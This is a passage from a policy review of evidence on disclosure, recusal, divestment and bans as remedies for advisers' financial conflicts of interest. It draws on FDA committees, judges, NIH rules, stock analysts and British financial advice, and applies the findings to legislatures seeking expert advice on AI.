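At most 3% of people who saw no disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of those who saw one. The rest had no preference or could not say. The bias against brokers was even clearer when the two loans cost the same. At least 95% of people who saw no disclosure recognized that the costs were equal, but only about half of those who saw one did. Most of the people who saw a disclosure and picked a loan picked the bank's.

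Lacko and Pappalardo used shortened forms so that people would notice the disclosure. They caution that it would affect fewer borrowers in a real sale, where many would never read it. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose money. FTC staff had already publicly criticized HUD's proposal, so they had a position to defend. But they tested three versions of the disclosure, including one they wrote themselves, and all three misled people.

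The forms already showed borrowers what each loan would cost, so they did not need to know what the broker earned. Any weight they gave to the broker's pay was a mistake. A legislator hearing advice about AI safety has no such figure to check, so knowing the adviser's interests is more useful. The harm to borrowers also came partly from requiring only one of two competing sellers to disclose. A committee could create the same kind of bias by making witnesses disclose shares in AI companies but not grants from donors who want stricter laws. Members might then assume that a witness who discloses nothing is neutral.

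### Why experts and lay people react differently

Training alone does not explain these results. The hospital staff who read about Serovux discounted heavily, while the emergency physicians who reviewed manuscripts did not discount at all, though both groups were professionals. Patients kept trusting their doctors, while borrowers with no special training overreacted. Dunn and colleagues mention one small study that included both lay readers and readers trained in ethics. Disclosing a financial conflict made little difference to how the lay readers interpreted research, and it eased the concerns of those trained in ethics.

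The prominence of the disclosure probably explains more. Lacasse and Leo's readers learned of the conflict at the start of a one-page story, and the borrowers saw a large sum of money beside the price they were comparing. The peer reviewers received the disclosure in a separate email, about a manuscript that would take them hours to assess. John and colleagues note that most experiments with clinicians showed each clinician several short abstracts with different disclosures, which makes the purpose obvious and may prompt people to give the answer they think they should. In the one clinician study that showed each person a single abstract, disclosure had no effect.

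What else people know about the adviser also matters. A patient has usually chosen the doctor and has past visits to go by, so one line in a letter is weak evidence against years of experience. The Americans in Kanter's survey trusted their own doctors far more than the profession as a whole. Clinicians reading about an unknown professor have no such experience to weigh against the conflict, and they know how drug companies have influenced research before. They have a reason to discount the findings and some idea of which way the bias runs, because a company that pays for a drug trial almost always wants the drug to succeed. It is harder to tell which way shares in an AI company would bias an adviser.

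### Legislators and their staff

A legislator will probably react to a disclosure as the Cleveland patients did when the adviser has helped the office for years, and as Lacasse and Leo's readers did when a stranger testifies. The same disclosure could then reduce the stranger's influence much more than the familiar adviser's, even if the familiar adviser has the larger stake, so trust would depend more on acquaintance than on the risk of bias.

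Committee staff who assess written testimony are more like the peer reviewers. They have time to read and some ability to check the reasoning. They will probably believe they have taken the witness's interests into account, but the journal trial is a reason to doubt it. A committee could test this on a small scale, as the journal did, by giving two staff members the same testimony but only one of them the disclosure. If their assessments don't differ over a dozen or so witnesses, the disclosures are probably not affecting the staff's judgment much. The committee would then need a specific instruction, such as having an independent expert check any estimate that favours the witness's company.

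News coverage of the largest payments to doctors may have lowered trust in all doctors. If coverage of fortunes in AI shares does the same to everyone who works on AI, academics with no financial interest will lose credibility too. Kanter and colleagues suggest that doctors without industry ties should advertise the fact. A witness with nothing to disclose could also say so, provided that someone checks.

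People also tend to leave out disclosures when they pass advice on. Dunn and colleagues describe a study of 425 newspaper articles about the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The academics whom journalists interviewed were more likely to overstate the danger or promote antiviral drugs if they had a conflict of interest, but only 3 of the articles mentioned any such conflict. Legislators often get expert testimony as a two-page staff memo. If the memo repeats a witness's estimate but omits the witness's interests, they are in the same position as those newspaper readers.

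## Recusal: evidence from drug advisory committees and courts

Disclosure relies on the recipient to correct for an adviser's bias, which few of the patients, reviewers and borrowers in the trials did well. Recusal removes the need for this correction because the adviser takes no part in the matter. Whether recusal improves the decision depends on how much conflicted advisers were influencing it and on who replaces them. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose expert committees vote on the record and include many members with ties to drug companies.

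### How the FDA's committees work

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. In difficult cases the agency first asks a committee of outside experts. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a report that the FDA commissioned, describes committees of about ten standing members, who serve for four years. Most are academics or practising doctors, and others represent consumers, patients and industry. The industry representative cannot vote. The FDA adds temporary members when it needs more expertise.

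At the meeting, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) presents its evidence and members of the public may speak. The committee then votes on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the FDA, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency acted in line with its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval.

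The FDA uses disclosure, recusal and waivers together. Before each meeting, advisory committee members list their financial interests on a form. Agency staff decide whether a member with an interest must be recused or can have a waiver, and an official opens the meeting by reading out the interests that required waivers. Some waivers let a member join the discussion but not vote. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers. Under guidance from 2008, the FDA grants them only to members whose relevant interests total $50,000 or less and whose expertise the committee needs.

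Like the FDA, a legislature that consults AI experts takes advice from outsiders who know the industry, keeps the final say, and makes decisions that can move share prices. But the FDA has its own scientists to check what the advisers tell it, and its committees answer narrow questions about one product. A committee member with shares in the sponsor also clearly gains from a yes vote, while it is seldom so clear which advice would benefit someone with shares in an AI company. The closest match to a committee member is an expert who sits on a legislature's AI commission. A witness at a hearing has no vote and is more like the members of the public who speak at FDA meetings.

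### How members with financial ties vote

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with the interests they had reported. The data cover 15,739 votes at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from those with no ties (1.16, p = 0.48). The association was stronger for members who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone (4.97, p = 0.005).

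If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 69% of members tied only to the sponsor would vote for it, and an odds ratio of 4.97 means that about 88% would. Among members with ties to both sides, about 64% would, and the difference from 60% could easily be due to chance.

The Milbank Quarterly's press release on the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, gives more detail on the kinds of tie. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it, and had no ties to its competitors, were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

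The difference may arise because an expert who works for several rivals depends less on any one of them, or because companies compete to hire the best-known experts, who have reputations to protect. In either case, a rule that simply counted ties would exclude the wrong people. The same reasoning applies to AI only when the companies have competing interests in the decision. If a bill would cost every large AI developer money, an adviser with shares in five of them has five financial reasons to oppose it.

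Other studies found weaker or different patterns. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined meetings from 2001 to 2004 for Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the FDA. Ackerley and colleagues then extended that study for the FDA. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh et al., 2021) examined a single committee over twenty years.

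| Study | Meetings | Members tied to the sponsor | Members tied to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Drugs, 2001–2004 | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Ackerley and colleagues | Drugs, vaccines and other biological products, devices, 2001–2008 | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Pham-Kanter | Drugs, 1997–2011 | 1.49 with no competitor ties, 1.16 with them | No detectable difference |
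| Khan and colleagues | Gastrointestinal drugs, 1998–2018 | 1.18 (0.56 to 2.39) | 0.94 (0.47 to 1.91) |

The first two rows show relative risks, meaning the share of members with ties who voted for the product divided by the share of members without ties who did. The last two rows show odds ratios. For both measures, a figure above 1 means that members with ties favoured the product more often. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

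These results conflict less than they seem to. Lurie and Ackerley grouped people who had ties only to the sponsor with people who also had ties to competitors. If only exclusive ties matter, as Pham-Kanter found, combining the two groups would hide much of the effect. Lurie's team also had just 11 usable meetings for this comparison and called it greatly underpowered. Khan's estimate comes from 33 votes by members with sponsor ties, and its interval includes both 1 (no lean) and Pham-Kanter's 1.49, so it neither confirms nor rules out the lean that Pham-Kanter found.

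In Lurie's data, members with ties to a competitor voted for the sponsor's drug more often than members without ties, apparently against their own interest. The FDA took this as evidence that financial ties were not biasing the votes, but Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may reflect sympathy with the whole industry. A yes vote might also help a competitor with a similar drug in development by setting a lenient precedent.

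### Would recusal have changed the outcomes?

Bias in individual votes does not always change a committee's decision. If two members of a twelve-person committee are each nine percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor gains about a fifth of a vote on average, which matters only when the vote is very close.

At 73% of the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, at least one person declared a conflict of interest. The FDA almost always let that person take part, and only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes at the 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, leaving out everyone with a conflict. Removing those votes would not have changed any result from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse.

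In Ackerley and colleagues' larger sample, removing them changed the result at 7 of 139 meetings. Four decisions became ties, two ties became decisions, and one vote reversed outright. That was a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the vaccine FluMist for young children would exceed its risks.

The FDA's supporters praised Lurie's study as proof that the existing policies worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie and colleagues concluded instead that the FDA should exclude members with large interests. They pointed out that removing conflicted members made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8.

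Much of that shift comes from counting fewer votes. If twelve members vote unanimously for a drug, removing three of them lowers the margin from 12 votes to 9 even if nobody was biased. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

The averages also hide some cases in which recusal would have mattered a great deal. In 2005 a committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, should stay on the market. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Lurie and colleagues cite this meeting, but it fell outside the period they studied. Because it is a single striking case picked out by newspapers,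 it is weak evidence of how often recusal would change a result. It does show that recusal can do so when many members have ties and the rest of the committee is split.

Subtracting votes afterwards also cannot remove the influence of what those members said in the discussion. The FDA describes contributing to the discussion as a member's main impact. Both teams therefore checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members were more favourable overall, and found no significant relationship. But some drugs are much better than others, and with fewer than 200 meetings that variation could easily hide a modest effect of persuasion.

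For a legislature, then, keeping a conflicted expert from voting on a commission's report may achieve little if that expert wrote the first draft.

### Speakers and patient groups

The FDA's recusal rules apply to committee members but not to everyone who addresses the committee. One expert in Lurie's data was recused from a committee meeting for having invented a competing product. The expert then gave a presentation in the public session of the same meeting and disclosed the conflict there.

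Ties are common among these public speakers. Of the 771 in Lurie's study, 284 disclosed a financial conflict, and 89% of those conflicts were with the sponsor. The FDA encouraged speakers to disclose but did not require it, so the true number may be higher. In a later study by Prasad and Matthew Abola, 31 of 103 speakers at meetings about cancer drugs reported ties to the companies seeking approval.

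In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026) reviewed 18 studies. They found mixed evidence that financial ties affect how voting members vote, but consistent evidence that public speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to testify in favour of the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If half of the speakers without ties supported a drug, these ratios would mean that 75% to 86% of speakers with ties supported it. Conflicts among members seem to have become less common after the 2007 law, but the reviewers saw no such trend among speakers.

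The fees and free travel need not have changed any speaker's mind, because a sponsor has good reason to bring people who already like its drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which sponsors had flown speakers to a meeting. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a hearing on a drug made by Sprout Pharmaceuticals. Many of the speakers who urged approval had received money from Sprout, for travel for example, or represented groups in a coalition called Even the Score that was campaigning on the issue. They may all have been sincere, but the committee was still misled if it took them for a fair sample of patients.

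Similarly, a legislative committee can learn from AI company staff, grateful customers and worried researchers and still get a distorted picture of opinion, because someone with a stake in the result decided who would come to testify.

Patients and consumers also have representatives on the committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched online for each representative's roles in advocacy groups and looked for drug companies among the groups' donors. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded that year. At 11%, a representative's group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

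These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company donors when they could not identify any. But they counted any group with such a donor, however small the donation. Earlier research they cite found that 12% of patient organisations received more than half of their money from industry, so many groups may depend on it only slightly. They did not examine how the representatives voted. The same questions arise about advocacy groups that depend on donors with a stake in AI policy.

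Representatives often did not mention these affiliations at the meetings. Even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded the group. The form members complete makes omissions likely, because the section on such relationships is titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention membership of organisations.

The FDA treats an advisory committee member's work for a sponsor-funded group as an "appearance issue" rather than a legal conflict of interest, and can let the member take part by granting a Section 502 waiver. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings but has never published one, although it does publish its waivers for formal conflicts of interest. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FDA knew about a particular tie and accepted it or never heard of it. They also can't dispute the reasons for a waiver, as they could if it were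 published. An unpublished waiver thus allows the member to take part with neither recusal nor public disclosure.

### What a committee loses by excluding people

The usual objection to recusal is that it excludes the people who know most, because companies hire them. Lurie and colleagues mention that a meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The Searle Civil Justice Institute reports that commentators inside and outside the FDA have warned that strict limits could make the agency's decisions worse.

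Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tested the claim about expertise. Using details of each member's degrees, research and grants, they found that members with industry ties generally published more and received more grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They then used a statistical model of voting to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias associated with financial ties. Members with ties were more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, but removing the ties would have changed that likelihood only slightly.

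An expert with ties can judge drugs more accurately than a replacement who has no ties but knows less. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all proposed drugs deserve approval. The expert votes for 95% of the good drugs and 25% of the bad ones, while the replacement votes for 80% of the good drugs and 35% of the bad ones. The expert votes yes more often (60% of the time, compared with 57.5%) and would look biased in a study of voting records, but is right 85% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the replacement. With different numbers the replacement would do better, and finding out which is the case requires knowing which drugs were good.

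Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied drug advisory committees after an act of Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and they voted for approval more often, the opposite of what critics of industry ties had wanted. The apparent effect of these ties also depended on how a conflict was defined. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely under a broader one.

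This is the most direct evidence against blanket exclusion, but it compares votes before and after a change in the law. The drugs under review may have changed too, and the extra votes for approval are not necessarily mistakes. Lurie and colleagues also dispute that committees have to choose between expertise and independence. Seven of the 16 committees they studied kept people with conflicts to 20% or less of appearances, which suggests to them that the FDA can find qualified people without ties if it tries hard enough. Khan and colleagues saw a similar change on the gastrointestinal committee, where members with conflicts cast about a third of votes before 2006 and about 10% or less in later years. The committee kept meeting, though Khan and colleagues did not measure whether its members knew less.

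The trade-off could be harsher in AI policy. Academic hospitals employ many specialists who can judge a drug trial without working for its sponsor, but the only people with direct knowledge of how a developer trains or tests its newest model may be its own staff. A limited waiver like the FDA's is useful here because it lets an employee explain the tests and answer questions, then leave before others discuss what the law should require. This works best when the facts can be separated from the recommendation, and less well when the expert mainly contributes a judgment, such as how likely a dangerous failure is.

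### What the correlations cannot prove

A sponsor setting up an advisory board will look for doctors who already think well of its drugs, and those doctors might have voted for approval without being paid. Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 4.97 could therefore reflect the fees, the sponsor's choice of advisers, or both.

If the fees cause the lean, a member who gave them up would gradually vote more like everyone else. If sponsors instead hire people who already favor them, giving up the fees would change nothing, but recusal would still remove the lean by removing the person. Similarly, an AI researcher who joined a safety company because they strongly believed in audits will probably keep recommending audits after selling their shares.

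The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that ties are harmless. These studies cover only members whom the FDA allowed to take part, after excluding people with the most serious conflicts. Members reported their own interests, so anyone who left something out would count as having no ties. And most of the studies treat a small consulting fee and a large shareholding alike.

Research on clinical guidelines, which expert panels write to advise doctors on treatments, has similar weaknesses. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, combined the results of earlier studies. Their estimate for guidelines is the relative risk of 1.26 that Lima and colleagues cite, which is compatible with no effect. For advisory committee reports it was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45). The interval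 excluded 1 only when the reviewers pooled both with opinion pieces and literature reviews (again 1.26, but from 1.09 to 1.44), an analysis they had not planned in advance.

Fifteen of their 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as by covering different drugs. If companies spend more on consultants for their most promising drugs, guidelines on those drugs will have more conflicted authors and will also, justifiably, be more favourable. The reviewers still advise doctors to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. This is a reasonable precaution, because a doctor who can choose between two equally expert guidelines loses nothing by following it.

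The voting records cannot show how much of the difference between committee members is caused by their conflicts of interest. The laboratory experiments fill part of this gap, because researchers assigned the interest themselves and could establish that it caused bias.

### Does recusal restore trust?

Judges have a longer tradition of recusal than expert advisers. Recusal is meant partly to protect public confidence, and a dispute in West Virginia, where voters elect the judges, gave researchers a way to test whether it does. Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company Massey, had spent more than $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to withdraw from a case involving Massey and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned a verdict against the company. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that Benjamin should have withdrawn.

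Shortly before that ruling, Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Campaign Support, Conflicts of Interest, and Judicial Impartiality*, ran an experiment in a telephone survey of about 1,000 West Virginians. Each person heard one of 24 versions of a story about an invented judge, Justice Anderson. Depending on the version, the head of an insurance company had given Anderson campaign contributions, paid for advertisements independently, or offered contributions that Anderson turned down. Years later the company had a $40 million case before the court. Someone asked Anderson to step aside, and he either agreed or voted anyway.

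When Anderson accepted the contributions and voted on the case, 34% of respondents thought he could be a fair and impartial judge, compared with 49% when he accepted them but stepped aside. Recusal therefore helped, but about half of respondents still did not trust him.

Gibson and Caldeira also combined three questions into a score from 0 to 1 for impartiality and legitimacy. A judge who took the money and then stepped aside scored 0.51, compared with 0.69 for one who refused the money and also stepped aside. Their later national survey, *Judicial Impartiality, Campaign Contributions, and Recusals* (2013), similarly found that recusal restored perceived fairness only partway to its level without a conflict.

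Gibson and Caldeira call recusal "only a weak palliative", which is too harsh a reading of their data. Two of their three questions were about whether Anderson could be fair and whether people would accept his decisions. The third was about how legitimate the court would be if every judge had joined it the way he did. They did not ask whether people trusted the ruling that the other judges made without him, and recusal is meant to protect that trust. A person could reasonably trust that ruling completely and still doubt a judge who had taken a litigant's money.

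By the standard of calibrated trust, some lasting doubt is appropriate. Anderson still has reasons to be grateful to the donor after stepping aside from one case, and they could affect his next case. Similarly, an AI adviser who sits out the discussion of one bill but keeps the shares still has a conflict when the next bill comes up. Legislators have good reason to put more trust in the advice they received on the first bill, but the recusal gives them little reason to trust the adviser more on the next.

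Other results suggest that people's trust was not well calibrated. Their trust barely depended on whether the contributions were large enough to have affected the election. In the May 2009 version of the paper, Gibson and Caldeira report that even when Anderson had refused the contributions, 49% of respondents were fairly sure he had a conflict of interest. A refused contribution is weak evidence of bias and, if anything, suggests independence. A legislator might be similarly suspicious of an adviser who discloses having declined equity in an AI company.

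Recusal also depends on who decides. Judges usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw. *Deciding Not to Decide* (2024), a study of recusals on the US Supreme Court, finds that justices' decisions to withdraw reflect policy and institutional goals as well as the legal rules. A justice whose vote would settle a case gives up more influence by withdrawing. At the FDA, staff decide whether advisory committee members must withdraw, so a member cannot choose to stay because the vote will be close.

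Strict recusal rules may also discourage people from creating conflicts. Benesh and co-authors studied 219 state supreme court elections in 22 states between 2010 and 2020, and found that states with stricter recusal rules attracted fewer campaign donations. These states may differ in other ways, so the rules may not be the cause. But a deterrent effect is plausible, because a donor who hopes for a favourable vote gains nothing if the judge has to recuse. An AI company that gives an adviser equity in the hope of influencing a bill would have the same reason to stop if the adviser then had to stay out of the drafting.

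## Divestment and bans: what happened when rules removed the interest

Divestment removes an adviser's interest and a ban stops people from acquiring one, while recusal leaves the interest in place. Researchers have studied divestment and bans far less than disclosure.

For *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025) screened 6,385 articles published since 2009 and found 81 that examined an actual policy on industry money in drug and device research, nearly all of them about disclosure. Thirty-four of the 81 surveyed existing policies, mostly by counting the journals that had one. Only 16 looked at a policy's effects, and three of those were controlled experiments. The reviewers found "little to no research" on remedies other than disclosure.

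*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* lists several stronger remedies that university committees commonly apply, including cutting a researcher's shareholding to below 5% of the company and ending the financial tie altogether. The list is not evidence that these remedies work. Of the 48 publications reviewed in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, 45 recommended remedies, but most did not explain how to carry them out.

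Divestment also depends on disclosure, because an institution can only order the sale of shares it knows about. Graham and colleagues collected studies that checked researchers' disclosures against public payment records. In the median study, 37% of the disclosures fully matched the records. In one study, only 15% of the doctors who had received $1 million or more from an orthopaedic device maker consistently named the company in their papers.

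The best evidence on removing an interest comes from a US research agency, Wall Street and British financial advice.

### The National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs its own laboratories and funds much of the country's medical research. From 2003, news stories accused hundreds of its scientists of questionable dealings, such as consulting for companies that stood to gain from NIH support. In February 2005 its director, Elias Zerhouni, announced reforms he called "drastic". According to Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules*, the reforms barred staff from side work, even unpaid, for any organisation with a financial interest in the agency's activities. Employees in key positions and their immediate families would also have to sell their shares in biomedical firms.

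Many staff objected, and the final rules in August were milder. SSTI's *Ban on Outside Consulting with Industry Remains in Force* reports that the agency had reviewed comments from staff, the public and scientific organisations. The agency loosened the limits on shares for most employees but kept restrictions on the most senior people. It also kept the consulting ban, which The Scientist called the most important restriction.

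A survey three years later asked 900 NIH research faculty about their work before and after the rules, and 70% replied:

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any relationship with industry | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| Consulting | 33.1% | 7.8% |
| Membership of a scientific advisory board | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Papers per researcher per year | 5.29 | 5.26 |

The rules clearly reduced financial ties, and the number of papers hardly changed. It is unknown whether the rules reduced bias, because the survey did not measure whether scientists' findings or decisions became less favourable to companies. The survey also had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of their own past relationships.

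The evidence on trust is just as indirect, because it consists of employees' guesses about public opinion. Of the faculty who replied, 45% believed that the rules had improved the public's trust in NIH, while 80% called the rules too restrictive and 77% said they hindered the agency's mission.

The rules may have driven away fewer experts than many people feared. James Battey, who directed one of the institutes and the agency's stem cell programme, announced almost immediately that he would leave because a family trust held shares that broke the new rules. He later changed his mind, as Relias Media's *NIH’s new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house* reports. In an early staff survey, almost 40% said they were leaving or considering it, according to Relias Media's *Scientists quitting NIH over conflict of interest rules*. But when NIH planned a survey of senior scientists and administrators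 who had left voluntarily since February 2005, it expected to find no more than 100.

In California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*, NIH deputy director Raynard Kington promises to argue for changing the rules if objective evidence shows that they harm recruitment, but adds that "we're not there yet". Such evidence is hard to collect because nobody keeps a list of the scientists who decided not to apply. A literature review by IDA, a non-profit that advises the US government, found that claims about federal ethics rules driving away scientists and engineers rest mostly on anecdote, which is a reason to doubt the claims but doesn't show that they are false.

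Even if few senior scientists left NIH, AI researchers might respond differently because they may have much more to lose than most NIH scientists did. A researcher with a large grant of shares in an AI developer could be giving up the equivalent of many years of a government salary.

### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

Large investment banks employ analysts who publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. The same banks earn fees from those companies for selling their new shares and bonds and for advising on mergers. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, banks paid analysts partly for the banking business they helped win, so an analyst who criticised a client could lose money.

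In 2003 ten of the largest US banks, later twelve, reached the Global Settlement with regulators. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), a dissertation from the Wharton School, gives the terms. The banks paid about $1.5 billion, including $460 million for independent research. They had to separate research from investment banking, stop tying analysts' pay to banking revenue, and keep analysts out of meetings held to win banking clients. Analysts lost a financial interest in pleasing the companies they covered, though nobody had to sell shares.

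The industry's own regulators tightened their rules for all banks at about the same time, which made a comparison possible. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how much more favourable each recommendation was than the median for the same share, then compared analysts whose bank did business with the company to analysts whose bank did not.

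Before the settlement, analysts at both the twelve banks that settled and the other banks were too favourable to companies that had a banking relationship with their employer. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks and had disappeared by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the others. The study counted bond sales and merger advice as relationships, as well as share sales, so it could detect conflicts that narrower studies missed.

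This is the strongest evidence that removing an interest can make advice less biased, but the twelve banks in the settlement had also paid large penalties and suffered damage to their reputations from the scandal. The rules for the other banks also aimed to separate research from banking, yet they achieved little. Larocque and her co-authors conclude that bias fell where banks now had more to lose from it. A legislature that asks advisers to divest but never checks whether they do could also see little improvement.

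### Analysts' credibility and the loss of talent

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that recommendations became less biased but also less informative overall. Favourable recommendations became rarer and more informative, meaning roughly that share prices responded to them more, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Analysts with a banking relationship were no longer more likely to recommend buying, but they were still reluctant to recommend selling.

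Some of the information may have been lost because many firms replaced five ratings with three at this time, and a "hold" on a three-point scale can cover opinions that used to get separate ratings. Investors responded more strongly to favourable ratings, as well-calibrated investors should if those ratings had become more reliable.

Investors may not have needed much protection in the first place. In *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) studied how prices and trading volumes responded when analysts changed their recommendations, and concluded that the market had properly discounted the advice of conflicted analysts, even during the boom. But market prices mostly reflect the judgment of large professional investors. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* examines a label that analysts used widely after the settlement for their best ideas. Institutions, unlike ordinary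 investors, could tell good top picks from bad ones. The label also went more often to banking clients, so some of the favouritism in ordinary ratings may have moved to top picks. Top picks were still better investments on average than other "buy" recommendations.

The settlement also made the job less attractive. At one major bank, analysts' median pay fell from about $1.15 million in 2001 to $647,500 in 2005, almost entirely because of smaller bonuses. The end of the technology boom probably explains part of the drop. *Regulations and Brain Drain* (2019) studied analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked as stars. Their yearly departure rate at investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, according to the Rotman School of Management, where two of the study's authors work. The rate did not change at firms without investment banking, which suggests that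 the market slump was not the only cause.

The Cato Institute's brief on the same research reports that 31.1% of the departing star analysts went to work for investors such as hedge funds and private equity firms. They continued to analyse companies, but the public no longer saw the results. The Wharton dissertation found that after these departures, banks lost business selling new shares in the industries their stars had covered, and initial public offerings became more expensive for the companies those banks served.

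In AI policy, the equivalent would be a capable researcher who refuses to divest and goes back to advising the company in private, so the legislature would lose the advice. The analyst studies measured the fall in bias and the loss of talent separately, and none shows whether investors were better off overall.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed in December 2025 to end the special restrictions, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court approved the change. Cook, in *Time to Move On*, argues that newer rules now cover the same conflicts, including at more than 250 other firms. Cook runs FINRA, the industry regulator that wrote most of those rules. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the requirement that a chaperone attend every conversation between analysts and bankers.

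Larocque's findings give some support to Levitt, since the industry-wide rules of 2003 did little on their own. But the study ends in 2009, and the present rule dates from 2015. Cook also points out that in 2014 analysts at several of the settling banks, and one at another firm, improperly sought business from the same company, so the settlement did not stop analysts at the banks it covered. FINRA punished all of them under its own rules.

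### The British ban on commissions

Before 2013, British financial advisers could recommend an investment and take a commission from the company that sold it. The Retail Distribution Review then required them to charge the client instead. It also required them to hold higher qualifications and to state whether they considered the whole market or only part of it.

A 2014 review for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, as one would expect if commissions had been biasing the advice. But the commission ban applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected advisers to compare with, and better-qualified advisers might have changed their recommendations anyway. Sales figures also can't show whether each client got a suitable product or trusted the adviser more.

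Access to advice got worse for people with little to invest. Clients accept a visible fee less readily than a commission hidden in a product's price, and a small portfolio may not justify the cost of an hour's advice. A government review in 2016 reported that the share of firms asking clients for at least £100,000 to invest had risen from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Several large banks had also stopped advising most of their customers, partly for other reasons.

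Commissions had both funded and biased the advice. The same may be true of some AI advice. A testing company can afford to send a specialist to a legislature for weeks because it hopes to sell tests. If a legislature excludes such companies and pays nobody to replace them, it may hear mostly from well-funded advocacy groups.

### Legislators' own shares and votes

Advisers are not the only people with shares. Legislators often own some themselves, and their votes are public, so researchers can compare the two.

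In September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and four days later it passed a revised version. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members with more of their own money in financial firms were more likely to support the rescue. Their investments may have influenced them, but a member who understands banking might both own bank shares and worry more about a collapse. Statistical adjustments for party, district and donations can't fully separate the two explanations.

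It is harder to find out whether selling shares changes what a legislator does. Tahoun's earlier study of Congress, from 2014, comes close to testing this, although it concerns government contracts rather than votes. Members tended to own more shares in companies that gave money to their campaigns, and companies where this link was stronger won more contracts. After members sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing and lost later contracts. The sales may have ended an exchange of favours, but the relationships may already have been ending, or members may have sold because the companies were in trouble.

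A better test would follow legislators who sold their shares for a reason unrelated to their opinions, such as a law forcing all members to sell at once. If their votes on similar bills then changed more than those of members who had owned no shares, the shares had probably been influencing them. If their votes stayed the same, they may have bought the shares because of views they already held.

### What a sale leaves behind

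The analyst studies show that bias can remain after the interest is removed. At the twelve settling banks, the bias that remained just after 2003 came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Newly hired analysts showed none. The longer-serving analysts no longer earned anything from banking clients, but they had formed their opinions of those companies when they still did.

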